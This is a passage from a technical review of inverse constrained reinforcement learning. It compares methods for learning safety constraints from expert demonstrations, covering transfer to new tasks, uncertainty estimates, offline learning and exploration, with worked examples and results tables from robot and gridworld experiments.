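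MOCI still forbade some safe cells that neither expert had visited. With the number of demonstrations fixed at 20, the share of safe cells it forbade rose slightly as the grid grew from 25 to 100 cells. The paper's accuracy measurements are evidence that the constraint is better, but the paper doesn't train an agent under it on a new task, so it gives no evidence that transfer is safer.

### Exploring before the new task is known

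*DIAL* (Yoo and Seo, 2025) transfers a policy along with the constraint. Yoo and Seo argue that single-task constraints can be so conservative that a new task has no feasible solution. However, an agent given only the policy may stop behaving safely when it trains on a new reward.

DIAL learns a distribution of possible costs from demonstrations of several tasks. It can then score a step by its average cost over the worst cases, known as conditional value at risk (CVaR). Suppose a step has a cost of 1 with probability 10% and no cost otherwise. Its average cost is 0.1, but over the worst 20% of cases the average is 0.5. A designer can change the 20% to make the agent more or less cautious, for example if the demonstrators took more risks than the new setting allows.

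While the constraint is changing, the policy is also trained to explore as widely as possible within the current risk limits. An agent on a new task starts from this policy instead of random actions. Yoo and Seo report that this approach is safer and succeeds more often than their baselines.

Whether the policy explores before or after the constraint is frozen may matter. If it enters a dangerous region that ĉ wrongly permits before the freeze, the next constraint update can raise that region's cost. But exploration can also raise the cost of safe regions that no expert used, so wide exploration makes varied demonstrations more important.

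### Is a separate constraint worth learning?

The methods described so far all learn a cost separate from the task reward. Hugessen and colleagues' simplified method instead combines the cost and its multiplier into one penalty, which amounts to correcting the reward. Yue and colleagues compare the two approaches and find a trade-off between efficient learning and safety on a new task.

**The cost of learning.** With S states, A actions, a largest reward R_max and a target accuracy ε, their upper bounds on the number of samples are, apart from logarithmic factors,

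corrected reward: 4γ² R_max² SA / ((1 − γ)⁴ ε²)

separate constraint: γ² σ² SA / ((1 − γ)⁶ ε²)

The term σ can widen the gap well beyond the extra factor of 1/(1 − γ)², because σ grows as the smallest reward advantage shrinks. With rewards and costs of at most 1 and a smallest advantage of 0.1, σ² is about 3,700. At γ = 0.9, the upper bound for a separate constraint is then about 93,000 times as high, compared with 100 times from the extra factor alone.

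A small example from the paper's appendix shows how a corrected reward can fail on a new task. A short route to the goal passes through a forbidden cell, and a longer route avoids it. The goal is worth 10 and γ = 0.7, so where the routes split, the short one is worth 4.9 and the long one 2.4. A penalty of 3 on the forbidden cell lowers the short route's value to 1.9, which explains why the expert takes the long one. The table shows what happens if only the goal's reward changes.

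| Reward at the goal | Short route with the penalty | Long, safe route |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| 12 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 20 | 6.8 | 4.8 |

Just above 12, the agent switches to the short, forbidden route. Yue and colleagues also make some movements random, but doubling the reward is enough to cause the switch. A Lagrangian learner could use the same penalty as a cost and raise its multiplier from 1 to about 1.7, which would make the long route better again. Under an exact hard constraint, no reward would make the short route acceptable.

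The guarantee for a separate constraint, Lemma 5.2, covers only forbidden state-action pairs that would earn more than the expert's choice on both the old task and the new one. Suppose a second lion lives in a field with nothing worth collecting. The original expert has no reason to go there, so the preference for minimal constraints leaves the field's cost at zero. If a new task puts a goal on the far side of the field, ĉ does not keep the agent away from this lion.

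The gridworld experiments test the easier case. Yue and colleagues changed the size of the reward and the randomness of movement, but they don't describe moving the goal to a part of the grid where the agent would face different prohibitions. Unlike agents with a fixed penalty, agents with a learned cost became safe and reached the expert's reward on all four grids. This is convincing evidence that a fixed penalty is fragile, but it doesn't show that a learned constraint covers dangers that a new task introduces.

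The two sides disagree less about transfer than the comparison suggests, because Yue and colleagues tested a fixed penalty, while Hugessen and colleagues recommend fitting a new multiplier on each new task. Their main remaining disagreement is whether the constrained learner is worth the extra effort during inference.

Having several tasks strengthens the case for separate multipliers during inference too. Kim and colleagues scale the shared constraint differently for each task, and note that applying inverse reinforcement learning to the pooled data would not do this. With a soft constraint, the right multiplier depends on the task. If incurring one unit of cost gains 1 unit of reward on one task and 10 on another, a multiplier of 2 stops the first agent from incurring any cost but barely affects the second. With a hard constraint, one sufficiently large penalty could explain both experts'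 behavior.

**Reward on a new task.** A safe agent may still do the new task poorly, because ĉ may forbid the best safe route. Theorem 5.7 bounds the loss when both the reward and the dynamics change. It assumes that ĉ already works well for the new reward under the old dynamics, then limits how much worse the change in dynamics can make it. If only the reward changes, the theorem adds nothing, because it already assumes the desired conclusion.

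Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study the reverse problem, where the constraints are known and the reward is not. They show that an inferred reward generalises to new dynamics and constraints only if the demonstrations determine it up to an added constant, which is a demanding condition. The result doesn't establish when a learned constraint will work with a new reward, because it concerns the transfer of a reward to new constraints.

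## Can an agent be more cautious where the constraint is uncertain?

Ordinary ICRL gives each state-action pair a single cost, regardless of how many samples support it. Several later methods also estimate how uncertain the cost is, so the agent can be more careful where evidence is scarce.

In the earlier three-route example, the learner took the unsafe route C in every run because nobody had sampled it and its learned cost was too low. Suppose the learner now adds an allowance for uncertainty to each learned cost. The allowance is small for A, which the expert demonstrated, and large for C. The budget is still 0.1.

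| Route | Reward | True cost | Learned cost | Learned cost plus allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| B | 8 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| C | 10 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.55 |

Always taking C would now exceed the budget, so the best policy takes it in only some runs. The share p of runs that take C must satisfy 0.55p + 0.03(1 − p) ≤ 0.1, so p can be at most about 13%. Average reward falls from 10 to about 6.5, and average true cost falls from 1 to about 0.13. The multiplier λ, which had dropped to zero, settles near 7.7, where A and C are worth the same.

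The remaining violations occur because the budget limits only the average cost. Even if the learner were certain that C is forbidden and gave it a cost of 1, the agent could still take C in 7% of runs, because route A uses only 0.03 of the 0.1 budget and trips on C can use the rest. Applying the limit to every run would prevent these trips, since A is the only route with a cost below 0.1. The reward would then be 6, and if C were actually safe, the agent would give up 4 units of reward without avoiding any violations.

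Published methods range from adding no caution in unfamiliar places to forbidding such places altogether.

### Randomness and lack of data

Xu and Liu (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Constraint Inference in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish uncertainty caused by randomness in the environment, such as gusts of wind, from uncertainty caused by a lack of data. More demonstrations can reduce only the second kind. Their method handles both, but only its handling of randomness makes the agent more cautious.

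To account for randomness, Xu and Liu replace the expected total cost of a run with its conditional value at risk, the measure that Yoo and Seo apply to single steps. They estimate it using a critic that predicts the whole distribution of total cost. Suppose a policy incurs a cost of 20 in 5% of runs and none in the others. Its average cost is 1, but its average over the worst 25% of runs is 4. Over the worst 95% it is 1.05, barely above the overall average. Xu and Liu list a level of 25% for two of their simulated robots and 95% for the other three, so by their own definition the constraint is barely risk-sensitive on those three.

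They also set the budget to 10⁻⁸, which is practically zero. With non-negative costs and a budget of exactly zero, the risk measure doesn't change which policies qualify, because the worst runs average zero only if all runs do. It can still affect training, since at the 25% level a rare violation counts up to four times as much as it would in an average over all runs.

For lack of data, the method uses dropout, which randomly disables parts of the constraint network to produce many slightly different copies. If H is the entropy of a yes-or-no prediction, the uncertainty about a trajectory is

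H(average score) − average of H(score)

The uncertainty is large when the copies' scores differ. Two copies that score a run 0.99 and 0.01 give an uncertainty of 0.64. If both score it 0.5, the uncertainty is zero, because both give the run the same even odds.

Xu and Liu try to reduce this uncertainty, rather than add it to the cost, by training the constraint on artificial trajectories. These come from two generative models, one trained on the expert's runs and the other on the learner's. The method labels every trajectory from the expert's model as permitted and every trajectory from the learner's model as forbidden.

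No expert checks these labels. The expert's model trains on a reward of 1 for ending where a recorded expert run ended, and 0 otherwise. In the lion example, both bridges lead to the same goal, so this reward alone does not rule out a generated "safe" run across the lion's bridge. The generated runs stay near the expert's mainly because the model also trains on the expert's runs.

In the gridworlds, the artificial runs removed some false prohibitions that ordinary ICRL had learned. This helps when the learned constraints are too strict, but it makes the agent less cautious in unfamiliar places.

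The main robot experiments added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every step. The table gives the percentage of runs with a violation, then the reward before the first violation, averaged over four training runs.

| Task | Worst share of runs | ICRL | Variational ICRL | Xu and Liu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 25% | 67 / 343 | 57 / 615 | 7 / 1,714 |
| Pendulum | 25% | 93 / 0.14 | 91 / 0.14 | 52 / 0.26 |
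| Ant | 95% | 52 / 965 | 37 / 642 | 42 / 1,314 |
| Walker | 95% | 0 / 167 | 0 / 92 | 0 / 400 |
| Swimmer | 95% | 90 / 91 | 88 / 106 | 86 / 177 |

The new method earned the most reward on all five tasks, so caution did not visibly reduce reward here. But compared with variational ICRL, it clearly reduced violations only on the two tasks with the 25% level. This suggests the safety gain came mostly from the risk measure, though the tasks also differ in other ways. Versions without the risk measure or without the artificial data also beat the older methods on most tasks.

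In a separate test where agents had the true constraint, averaging over the worst runs usually led to fewer violations than a plain average. But it sometimes made the agents too cautious to earn much reward.

In the gridworld tests, the learned constraint or policy training, rather than random moves, probably caused most of the violations on the map where the method did worst. On three 7-by-7 maps, the environment replaced 1% of the agent's moves with random ones. The method's violation rates were 13%, 9% and 34%, compared with 35%, 33% and 45% for variational ICRL. On a ten-step route, 1% noise produces a random move in fewer than 10% of runs, so it can't explain most of the 34%. With 0.1% noise, the rate on that map was still 38%.

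### When the simulator is wrong

A simulator can also misrepresent how the world responds to the agent. *Robust Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Model Misspecification* (2024) reports that this mismatch can make the inferred constraint unreliable and lead to unsafe movements. To address this, the method trains the agent against an opponent, a second policy whose interference simulates the effect of the simulator's errors. It then adjusts the constraint until the policy that can withstand this opponent matches the demonstrations.

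In the earlier braking example, an opponent that could weaken the brakes as much as the oil did would make the car start braking 40 metres from the tree instead of 25. If the real brakes work as well as the simulated ones, this robustness makes the car brake 15 metres earlier than necessary. The opponent protects only against the kinds of interference that the designer allows. Since it changes the dynamics, it offers no direct protection against a cost function that misses a hazard.

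### Learning a distribution over constraints

A Bayesian learner keeps every constraint that might explain the demonstrations and gives each one a probability. In their survey, Liu and colleagues describe a version by Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown that repeatedly samples a set of forbidden states and a penalty weight, then calculates how probable the demonstrations are given both.

The three routes from the lion example, with the same rewards and β = 1, show how this should work. Before seeing any data, the learner assigns the lion's bridge and the detour each a 50% chance of being forbidden.

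| Demonstrations of the upper bridge | Chance that the lion's bridge is forbidden | Chance that the detour is forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 89% | 50.0% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 50.8% |

The demonstrations contain almost no information about the detour, so the probability that it is forbidden hardly changes. A learner that kept only the most probable constraint would lose the distinction between the two routes, because that constraint forbids both. Averaging over all the constraints keeps the distinction.

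The calculation needs a list of states, which is why the researchers tested it mainly on small discrete problems. Variational ICRL, from the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, approximates the idea with a neural network. For each state-action pair the network outputs two positive numbers, u and v, which define a distribution over the permissibility score ζ:

ζ(s, a) ~ Beta(u, v), with ĉ = 1 − ζ

The average score is u / (u + v), and the distribution narrows as u + v grows. Training maximises

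E[log P(demonstrations | ζ)] − Σ KL(Beta(u, v) ‖ Beta(u₀, v₀))

The first term is the usual likelihood. The second penalises each distribution for moving away from a starting distribution, the prior. With an illustrative prior of Beta(9, 1), which means "probably safe", the penalty is 5.8 for a switch to Beta(1, 1), "no idea", and 21.7 for a switch to Beta(1, 9), "probably forbidden". It is 0.8 for a move to Beta(90, 10), which has the same average score but is far more certain. The term therefore discourages prohibitions, as the regulariser of Anwar and colleagues does, and also unjustified certainty.

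A distribution over costs makes the agent more cautious only if the policy's training takes the distribution's width into account. For example, if the learner draws ten costs for a single step, the training has to use how much those costs vary.

| Distribution of ζ | Average cost | Chance that at least one of ten costs exceeds 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 0.5 | 100% |
| Beta(9, 1) | 0.1 | 76% |
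| Beta(90, 10) | 0.1 | 3% |

If the agent has to satisfy every sampled constraint, it will usually avoid the step with Beta(9, 1) and accept the one with Beta(90, 10). If the learner averages the samples, it treats the two steps the same despite the extra uncertainty about the first.

Published accounts disagree about which of these variational ICRL does, even though the two papers share three authors. Liu and colleagues attribute its low violation rates to making the agent satisfy all the sampled constraints. Subramanian, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, write that it returns the average constraint, which contains no information about confidence. An appendix figure in the benchmark shows two versions, one with the suffix "VaR". If that stands for value at risk, this version uses a quantile of the cost, which depends on the width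 of the distribution.

Variational ICRL had lower violation rates in the benchmark, and its reward on Walker was about a quarter below that of maximum-entropy ICRL. Both results fit the claim that it is more cautious. But the two methods also differ in their regulariser, so the results don't isolate the effect of sampling.

### Asking for a chosen level of confidence

Subramanian and colleagues let the user set how cautious the constraint is by picking a confidence level. Their method then looks for the least restrictive constraint that is, with that confidence, at least as strict as the true one. It also learns a Beta distribution, but for the score of a whole run, and they interpret that score as the share of people who would judge the run safe.

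The method uses a low quantile of the score instead of its average. At 90% confidence, this is the value that the true score has a 90% chance of matching or exceeding. The resulting costs are 0.90 for Beta(1, 1), 0.23 for Beta(9, 1) and 0.14 for Beta(90, 10). Beta(9, 1) and Beta(90, 10) have the same average, but Beta(9, 1) now has the higher cost because it is less certain.

To obtain the distribution, a network compares the run with each demonstration and outputs two numbers between 0 and 1, which act as fractional votes for "feasible" and "infeasible". More demonstrations add more votes, which narrows the distribution and makes the constraint less restrictive at the same confidence level.

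This also lets the user check whether there are enough demonstrations. The user sets a confidence level and a minimum reward, and collects more demonstrations if the resulting policy earns less than the minimum. On Walker, at 80% confidence, reward increased as the number of demonstrations rose from 100 to 200 to 300. A minimum reward of 2,000 required more demonstrations than a minimum of 1,000.

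In another Walker experiment, the researchers kept the number of demonstrations at 150 and tried confidence levels of 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. Violations and reward both fell as confidence rose. They found that 70% to 80% gave the best balance between the two across their tasks. At 70%, the method's violation rate during training eventually dropped below 30% on every simulated robot except Pendulum, and the method generally did better than earlier ones on both violations and reward.

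Confidence and violation rate measure different things, although the researchers expect 70% confidence to keep the violation rate below 30%. If 70% of learned constraints are strict enough and the agent obeys its constraint perfectly, the violation rate averaged over many learned constraints will be at most 30%. But any one of the faulty constraints could still produce an agent that breaks the true constraint in every run.

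The confidence level also applies to each run separately, so it doesn't account for the agent's tendency to find the runs whose scores are most inflated. Subramanian and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot guarantee the policy will obey the true constraint.

The method is also slow because it compares every sampled run with every demonstration. The researchers say it does not scale well to very large sets of demonstrations, even though such sets would make its estimates less restrictive.

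### Allowing only what the demonstrations guarantee

The most cautious approach does not estimate uncertainty at all. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* describes each policy by its feature expectations, the discounted totals of certain measured quantities:

f(π) = expected sum over t of γᵗ · f(sₜ, aₜ)

A new policy counts as safe only if its feature expectations equal a weighted average of the demonstrated ones (that is, lie in their convex hull).

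Suppose there are two features, time on rough ground and time at high speed. Three safe policies have totals of (0, 0), (6, 2) and (2, 6), so their convex hull is a triangle. The true constraint, which the learner doesn't know, is that the two totals must sum to at most 8.

| New policy | Sum of the totals | Safe? | In the hull? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 4) | 8 | Yes | Yes |
| (5, 5) | 10 | No | No |
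| (7, 0) | 7 | Yes | No |

The method forbids (7, 0), even though it is safe, because the demonstrations also fit a constraint that would rule it out. For example, all three demonstrated policies satisfy the rule "at most 6 on rough ground", but (7, 0) violates it. For every point outside the hull, there is a constraint that fits the demonstrations and excludes that point. The paper therefore concludes that the hull is the largest set a learner can guarantee is safe using only the demonstrations.

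The guarantee requires the true cost to be a weighted sum of the chosen features and every demonstrated policy to be within the true budget. The feature totals also have to be accurate, but a few recorded runs give only estimates. The demonstrators do not need to be good at their tasks. The argument should also hold under new dynamics if the cost depends on the features in the same way and the new policy's feature totals are in the hull.

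Keeping the agent inside the hull can reduce its reward, because the best policy in the hull is truly optimal only if the hull contains an optimal policy. This is hard to satisfy with many features. Ten demonstrated policies span at most nine dimensions, so with 113 features, a new policy has to match the experts exactly in at least 104 independent directions to be in the hull. In the three-route example, with one feature per route, the hull contains only route A, which has a reward of 6 and a true cost of zero.

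In their survey, Liu and colleagues repeat Kim and colleagues' objection that the learner can only replay old behaviour, and add that a policy counts as infeasible if it explores state-action pairs outside the demonstrations. The objection holds if every state-action pair has its own feature, but it is too strong when there are only a few broad features. For example, a policy with feature totals of (4, 4) is in the hull even if it visits states that no expert has visited.

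Broad features make the method more useful on new tasks, but they make its guarantee more likely to fail. If the features record speed and distance but not lions, a route over the lion's bridge can have the same totals as a safe route, so it will fall inside the hull and be allowed.

A defender of the hull could also reply that Kim and colleagues get their extra flexibility from assuming that the true constraint belongs to a known class, not from the demonstrations. The hull wastes information if the designer has good reason to believe that assumption. Otherwise, forbidding (7, 0) is reasonable, because the demonstrations cannot show that it is safe.

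### Are the estimates reliable far from the data?

In the three-route example, the violations fell because C received an allowance of 0.5. If the learner had given C the same allowance as A, 0.01, C's adjusted cost would have been 0.06, and the agent would have taken C in every run, as it did without any allowance. The extra caution helps only if the method detects that C is unfamiliar.

In exact Bayesian inference, a probability stays at its prior when there is no relevant evidence. Variational ICRL doesn't guarantee this, because the term in its training objective that pulls each distribution towards the prior covers only state-action pairs in the training data. Elsewhere, the network extrapolates u and v, just as an ordinary classifier extrapolates the cost. It could output a confident distribution such as Beta(90, 10) for a place that neither the expert nor the learner has visited.

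The confidence-aware method has a similar weakness, because repeated evidence about one route can make the learner confident about another. Suppose 100 nearly identical demonstrations show route A, and the network has never trained on anything like C. If the network wrongly outputs 0.3 votes for "feasible" and 0.01 for "infeasible" in each of the 100 comparisons, the totals for C are 30 and 1. Adding one to each total, for a uniform prior, gives the distribution Beta(31, 2), and C's score at 90% confidence is 0.88.

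Dropout can fail here too, because the copies of the network share most of their weights and all of their training data, so they can make the same wrong prediction. Training them on artificial trajectories may make their predictions more similar, but it adds no new observations of what the expert avoids.

The agent's search for reward makes this worse, as it does with errors in the learned cost, because it tends to lead the agent to places where the method underestimates the uncertainty.

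Subramanian and colleagues tested these estimates most directly. They simulated 500 runs, half feasible and half infeasible, grouped them by predicted probability of being feasible, and measured how far off the predictions were. Their method had a smaller average error than variational ICRL on four simulated robots and a similar error on Pendulum.

However, they don't report how the error changes with distance from the demonstrations, and the average can be low even if the predictions that matter most are badly wrong. If 480 of the 500 predictions were perfectly calibrated, and the other 20 gave unsafe runs in unfamiliar places a 95% chance of being feasible, those 20 would add at most 0.038 to the average error. But an agent could learn to keep repeating one of those unsafe runs.

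Variational ICRL had mixed results in the 2026 comparison by Papadopoulos and Vouros, but the published figures give only the true cost, so they don't establish whether an agent can be more cautious where the constraint is uncertain.

Visit counts would be a more trustworthy measure of uncertainty, since a place with no visits always gets the maximum. The worst-case bound of Yue and colleagues uses visit counts, but it shrinks so slowly as visits accumulate that an agent relying on it would do almost nothing.

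A better experiment would remove every demonstration that passes through one part of the map, retrain the constraint, and check whether the estimated uncertainty rises there. It would also have to keep the learner's own runs out of that area, because the constraint is trained on those runs too. Subramanian and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations but not which places the demonstrations covered.

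## Can a constraint be learned and corrected without unsafe exploration?

An uncertainty estimate can identify a state as unfamiliar, but not whether it is dangerous. Ordinary ICRL gathers that evidence by running a policy that visits the state, which is harmless in a simulator but can cause harm on a real machine.

In the lion example, the simulator has no lion, so the learner can infer the constraint without an accident. It crosses the lower bridge and finds a faster way to the goal, which suggests that the expert took the detour to avoid something. If the learner could discover the faster route another way, it wouldn't have to cross the bridge. Anwar and colleagues suggested learning constraints from logged data alone, for example in plant control, where even a simulator without the constraint is hard to build.

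### Learning from recorded violations

*Learning Constraints from Offline Demonstrations via Superior Distribution Correction Estimation* (Quan, Xu and Liu, 2024) introduced ICSDICE, a method of this kind. It uses a fixed dataset of runs by a safe expert and runs by other policies that may have broken the constraint.

In their survey, Liu and colleagues explain a method based on superior distributions, which are occupancy measures that some policy could produce and that earn more reward than the expert's. If the expert is optimal, each one must break the constraint somewhere, like the better trajectories in Chou and colleagues' method. The learner therefore assigns a positive cost to at least one state-action pair in each superior distribution, choosing only from pairs the expert never visited.

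To find these distributions without an environment, the method maximises

Σ ρ(s, a) · r(s, a) − b · D(ρ ‖ ρ_O)

where ρ_O is the occupancy of the dataset, D measures how far ρ departs from it, and b sets the strength of that penalty. The solution must also obey the conservation rule for occupancies and stay off pairs that are already forbidden.

Suppose 10% of the recorded runs cross the lion's bridge (reward −10) and 90% take the upper bridge (−12). If D is the KL divergence and each route counts as a single choice, the best ρ puts 45% of its weight on the lion's bridge at b = 1 and 86% at b = 0.5. Both mixtures have a higher average reward than the expert, so the method infers that something on the route over the lion's bridge is forbidden. If no recorded run crosses that bridge, its weight is zero for every b, and the method produces no evidence against it.

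A policy trained on the same data probably won't use a bridge missing from that data either. The gap becomes dangerous when a different learner explores under the frozen constraint.

Zhang and colleagues object that someone first has to collect the unsafe data. In the standard benchmark, each of the five tasks comes with 200,000 transitions from suboptimal policies, and they found that between 23% and 74% of these transitions break the true constraint. That is roughly 45,000 to 148,000 violating steps per task.

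The objection is weaker where accident records already exist, because learning from them doesn't require new accidents. A new machine has no such records, so someone would have to let it fail to produce them.

### Imagining the violations instead

Counterfactual KKT, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, tries to infer the constraint from safe demonstrations alone. It fits a neural network f̂ to the expert's recorded transitions, so that f̂(s, a) predicts the next state. It then uses this model to imagine what would have happened if the expert had acted differently:

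1. Take 24 consecutive steps from a demonstration.
2. Add random noise to each action, and use f̂ to predict where the altered actions lead. Repeat this 64 times.
3. Score each imagined run by its reward over the 24 steps plus an estimate V̂ of the reward still to come from its last state.
4. Score the expert's own actions in the same way, starting from the same state and using the same model.
5. Keep the imagined runs that score higher than the expert's.

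A run that the method keeps is called a counterfactual. Zhang and colleagues prove that a counterfactual must break the constraint somewhere if the expert is perfectly optimal and the model and future values are exact. If it didn't break the constraint, the expert could have followed it, continued safely and earned more reward.

The method uses the estimate V̂ to reject short-term gains that lead to larger losses later. If a lunge gains 5 extra units over 24 steps but leaves the robot off balance, so that it loses 8 units later, the method discards the run because it scores 3 units below the expert's.

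**The counterfactual loss.** The learned constraint in this method can be negative, and ĉ ≤ 0 means "permitted". For each counterfactual on the simulated robots, training minimises

max(1 − average of ĉ along the run, 0)²

The proof only establishes that at least one of the 24 steps is forbidden, but this loss raises ĉ on all of them. If a counterfactual has six forbidden steps and 18 safe ones, the loss pushes ĉ up equally on both, and other data has to bring it back down on the safe steps.

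**The optimality conditions.** The rest of the evidence comes from the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, which describe the solution of a constrained problem. At such a solution, anything that would increase the reward has to run into the constraint or the dynamics. For each expert transition from s to s′, the method defines

L = −r + λĉ + ν · (f̂(s, a) − s′)

and minimises

‖∇L‖² + 10 · max(ĉ, 0)² + 0.01 · (λĉ)² + 0.1 · |ĉ|

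Here λ is the Lagrange multiplier for the constraint in the expert's problem, and ν is the multiplier for the dynamics. The gradient is with respect to the state and action.

The first term is small when the effects of the reward, dynamics and constraint on the expert's behaviour balance. Suppose a robot earns one more unit of reward for each extra unit of speed, yet the expert holds its speed at 0.5. If the dynamics don't explain this, λ times the slope of ĉ must equal 1, so ĉ must rise with speed at that point. The second term penalises a ĉ that forbids anything the expert did. The third allows λ to be positive only at the constraint's boundary, and the fourth keeps ĉ from becoming very negative on all the expert's data.

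In the exact conditions, ν links each step to the next. When Zhang and colleagues trained with those links, the loss became infinite or undefined on two robots and the reward collapsed on the others, so they treat each transition separately. This gives ν more freedom to balance the reward by itself, and a flat ĉ can therefore sometimes satisfy the first term even where a real constraint exists.

Their ablation measures the share of the benchmark's suboptimal transitions that each version permits.

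| Task | True constraint | KKT terms only | Counterfactuals only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed limit | 77% | 99% | 0% | 68% |
| Ant, joint-speed limit | 63% | 89% | 0% | 53% |
| Hopper, foot-angle limit | 45% | 59% | 0% | 24% |
| HalfCheetah, position limit | 51% | 39% | 0% | 36% |
| Walker, speed limit | 26% | 69% | 0% | 20% |

The method forbids everything when it uses only counterfactuals, and usually permits too much when it uses only the KKT terms. Using both brings the share it forbids closer to the true share, though it still forbids too much on every task.

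Even when the share is roughly correct, the method may forbid the wrong states. Given a random safe state and a random unsafe one, the full version scores the unsafe one higher 99% of the time on HalfCheetah, but only 62% on Ant with the joint-speed limit and 60% on Hopper. Guessing would achieve 50%.

### Results against ICSDICE

Zhang and colleagues then trained policies offline under each learned constraint, with ten random seeds. The table gives the average number of violating steps per 1,000-step episode.

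| Task | ICSDICE | Counterfactual KKT |
|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed limit | 87.5 | 2.8 |
| Ant, joint-speed limit | 82.3 | 15.3 |
| Hopper, foot-angle limit | 110.6 | 17.6 |
| HalfCheetah, position limit | 83.0 | 54.3 |
| Walker, speed limit | 170.1 | 74.3 |

Counterfactual KKT had fewer violations on all five tasks. It earned more reward on the joint-speed and Hopper tasks but less on the other three.

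Only the constraint was learned entirely from safe data. To keep the comparison with ICSDICE fair, these policies were still trained on the 200,000 suboptimal transitions, except those the learned constraint forbade. The experiment is therefore evidence that the constraint can be learned without unsafe data, but it doesn't test a complete system that never needs unsafe data.

The filtering also makes it harder to attribute the drop in violations to the learned constraint. On Hopper, the constraint barely separates safe states from unsafe ones, yet violations were 84% lower than with ICSDICE. One possible reason is that the filtering removed about three quarters of the suboptimal data, so the policy relied more on the expert's data. A policy trained only on the expert's transitions would have been a useful baseline.

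Tests in four two-dimensional mazes give more direct evidence, because a planner used the learned map to choose a route. The overlap between the learned and true forbidden areas (their intersection divided by their union) averaged 0.71, compared with 0.43 for ICSDICE. To compute this overlap, the researchers counted the 15% of cells with the highest cost as forbidden for every method, so the score reflects how well a method ranks cells more than how well it learns the boundary.

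Agents following routes planned with counterfactual KKT spent 4% to 9% of their time steps in forbidden areas, compared with 14% to 21% for ICSDICE. Even when the planner had the true map, agents spent up to 6% of their time steps there, because the controller cut the corners of the planned routes.

### How far can the imagined runs be trusted?

The model f̂ learns only from the expert's transitions, but the method uses it to predict the results of very different actions. On the simulated robots, actions range from −1 to 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 2, so at least 62% of the altered action values end up at −1 or 1. The runs start near the demonstrations, but their actions are closer to random than to small variations on the expert's.

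Prediction errors also accumulate. If each step adds an error of 0.01 and the model enlarges existing errors by 10% per step, the total is 0.21 after 12 steps, 0.88 after 24 and 9.6 after 48. In the experiments, 24 steps gave the fewest violations on every task. On HalfCheetah, doubling the number of steps to 48 raised violations from 54 to 80, although the results varied too much between seeds to show that model error was the cause.

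Zhang and colleagues checked the counterfactuals against the true constraint and found that most of the labels were right. Between 92% and 100% of the counterfactuals contained at least one forbidden state, depending on the task, and 75% to 100% of their individual states were forbidden.

This check applies the true constraint to states that the model predicted, but it doesn't test whether the same actions would take the real robot to those states. On HalfCheetah, no counterfactual was past the position limit after one step, yet 87% of all counterfactual states were past it. A typical counterfactual must therefore cross the limit within the first few steps, which a real robot could do only if it started very close to the limit. The model may be overestimating how far the robot moves.

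The researchers also compared the counterfactuals with the suboptimal dataset, not with the imagined runs that the method rejected. On the joint-speed task, every counterfactual broke the constraint after one step, so almost any large change of action may break it. Without violation rates for the rejected runs, it isn't clear how much the comparison with the expert's score contributes.

The theoretical analysis of wrong dynamics covers a simpler version of the method, for cases where the designer knows the form of the constraint and only has to find a number, such as the position of a line. If the model's weights change by a small amount Δψ, the recovered solution z changes by at most

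‖Δz‖ ≤ K · ‖Δψ‖ + a term of order ‖Δψ‖²

where K depends on the problem. This rules out sudden jumps near a well-behaved solution. It doesn't give a value for K or say how large a change counts as small.

With one demonstration per task, this version placed HalfCheetah's limit at −2.98 and Ant's at −2.05, while the true limit for both is −3. The error for Ant is on the cautious side. ICSDICE, fitting the same kind of line, placed Ant's limit at −3.99, which would let the robot go almost a full unit too far.

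No similar bound covers the counterfactuals, where a small error can reverse a label. Suppose a safe alternative earns 0.1 less than the expert's actions, but the model overestimates its reward by 0.2. The alternative then appears to earn 0.1 more, and the method treats this as evidence that it is forbidden. An imperfect expert causes the same problem, because a safe improvement on a clumsy gait also appears to be forbidden.

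The method can also miss hazards. If a shortcut over the lion's bridge brings more reward only after 100 steps, a 24-step run ends before that reward arrives, and the score depends on V̂. But V̂ was trained only on runs over the upper bridge, so it may not reflect that the other route is faster. The experiments avoid this difficulty because the robots are rewarded for speed and the maze agent for being close to its goal, so a dangerous shortcut increases reward almost immediately.

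### Choosing where to explore

A learner that has to explore can still choose its samples well. Yue and colleagues propose two algorithms for this, both based on their bound on the cost error for each state-action pair. The bound shrinks as the learner visits that pair more often.

BEAR (Bounded Error Aggregate Reduction) replaces the task reward with this bound, so the exploring agent gets the most reward where the cost is most uncertain. It goes there, updates its estimates and repeats until the remaining error is below a target. Nothing in this objective discourages the agent from visiting dangerous places, so it is drawn to a bridge that nobody has crossed even if crossing is unsafe.

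PCSE (Policy-Constrained Strategic Exploration) does the same but considers only policies that could turn out to be optimal. A policy qualifies if its estimated reward is close to the best available and its estimated cost is at most

lowest achievable estimated cost + 4ε + α

where ε is the current error bound. The limit on cost looks like a safety rule, but it is very loose at first. With γ = 0.9 and costs of at most 1, no policy can have a total cost above 10. The error bound starts at 10, so the limit is at least 40 and excludes nothing. It can begin to exclude policies only once ε has dropped below 2.5. Even then it limits the estimated cost, which may be wrong about the lion.

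The reward condition has the opposite effect. Yue and colleagues include it because constraints are likely to be in high-reward places, so PCSE deliberately explores places that the expert may have avoided due to a constraint.

The guarantees limit samples, not violations. With S states and A actions, and apart from constants and logarithms, BEAR needs at most

σ² · S · A / ((1 − γ)² ε²)

samples to bring the error in total cost down to ε. In the earlier grid with 100 states and 4 actions, this comes to about 50 trillion for ε = 0.1. PCSE can replace the factor 1 / ((1 − γ)² ε²) with

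(6ε′ + α)² / (g² ε²)

if that is smaller. Here ε′ is the error bound one round earlier, and g is the smallest gap in future cost between actions. If α is zero and the last round halves the error, the bound falls to about 700 billion for g = 1 but doesn't improve for g = 0.1.

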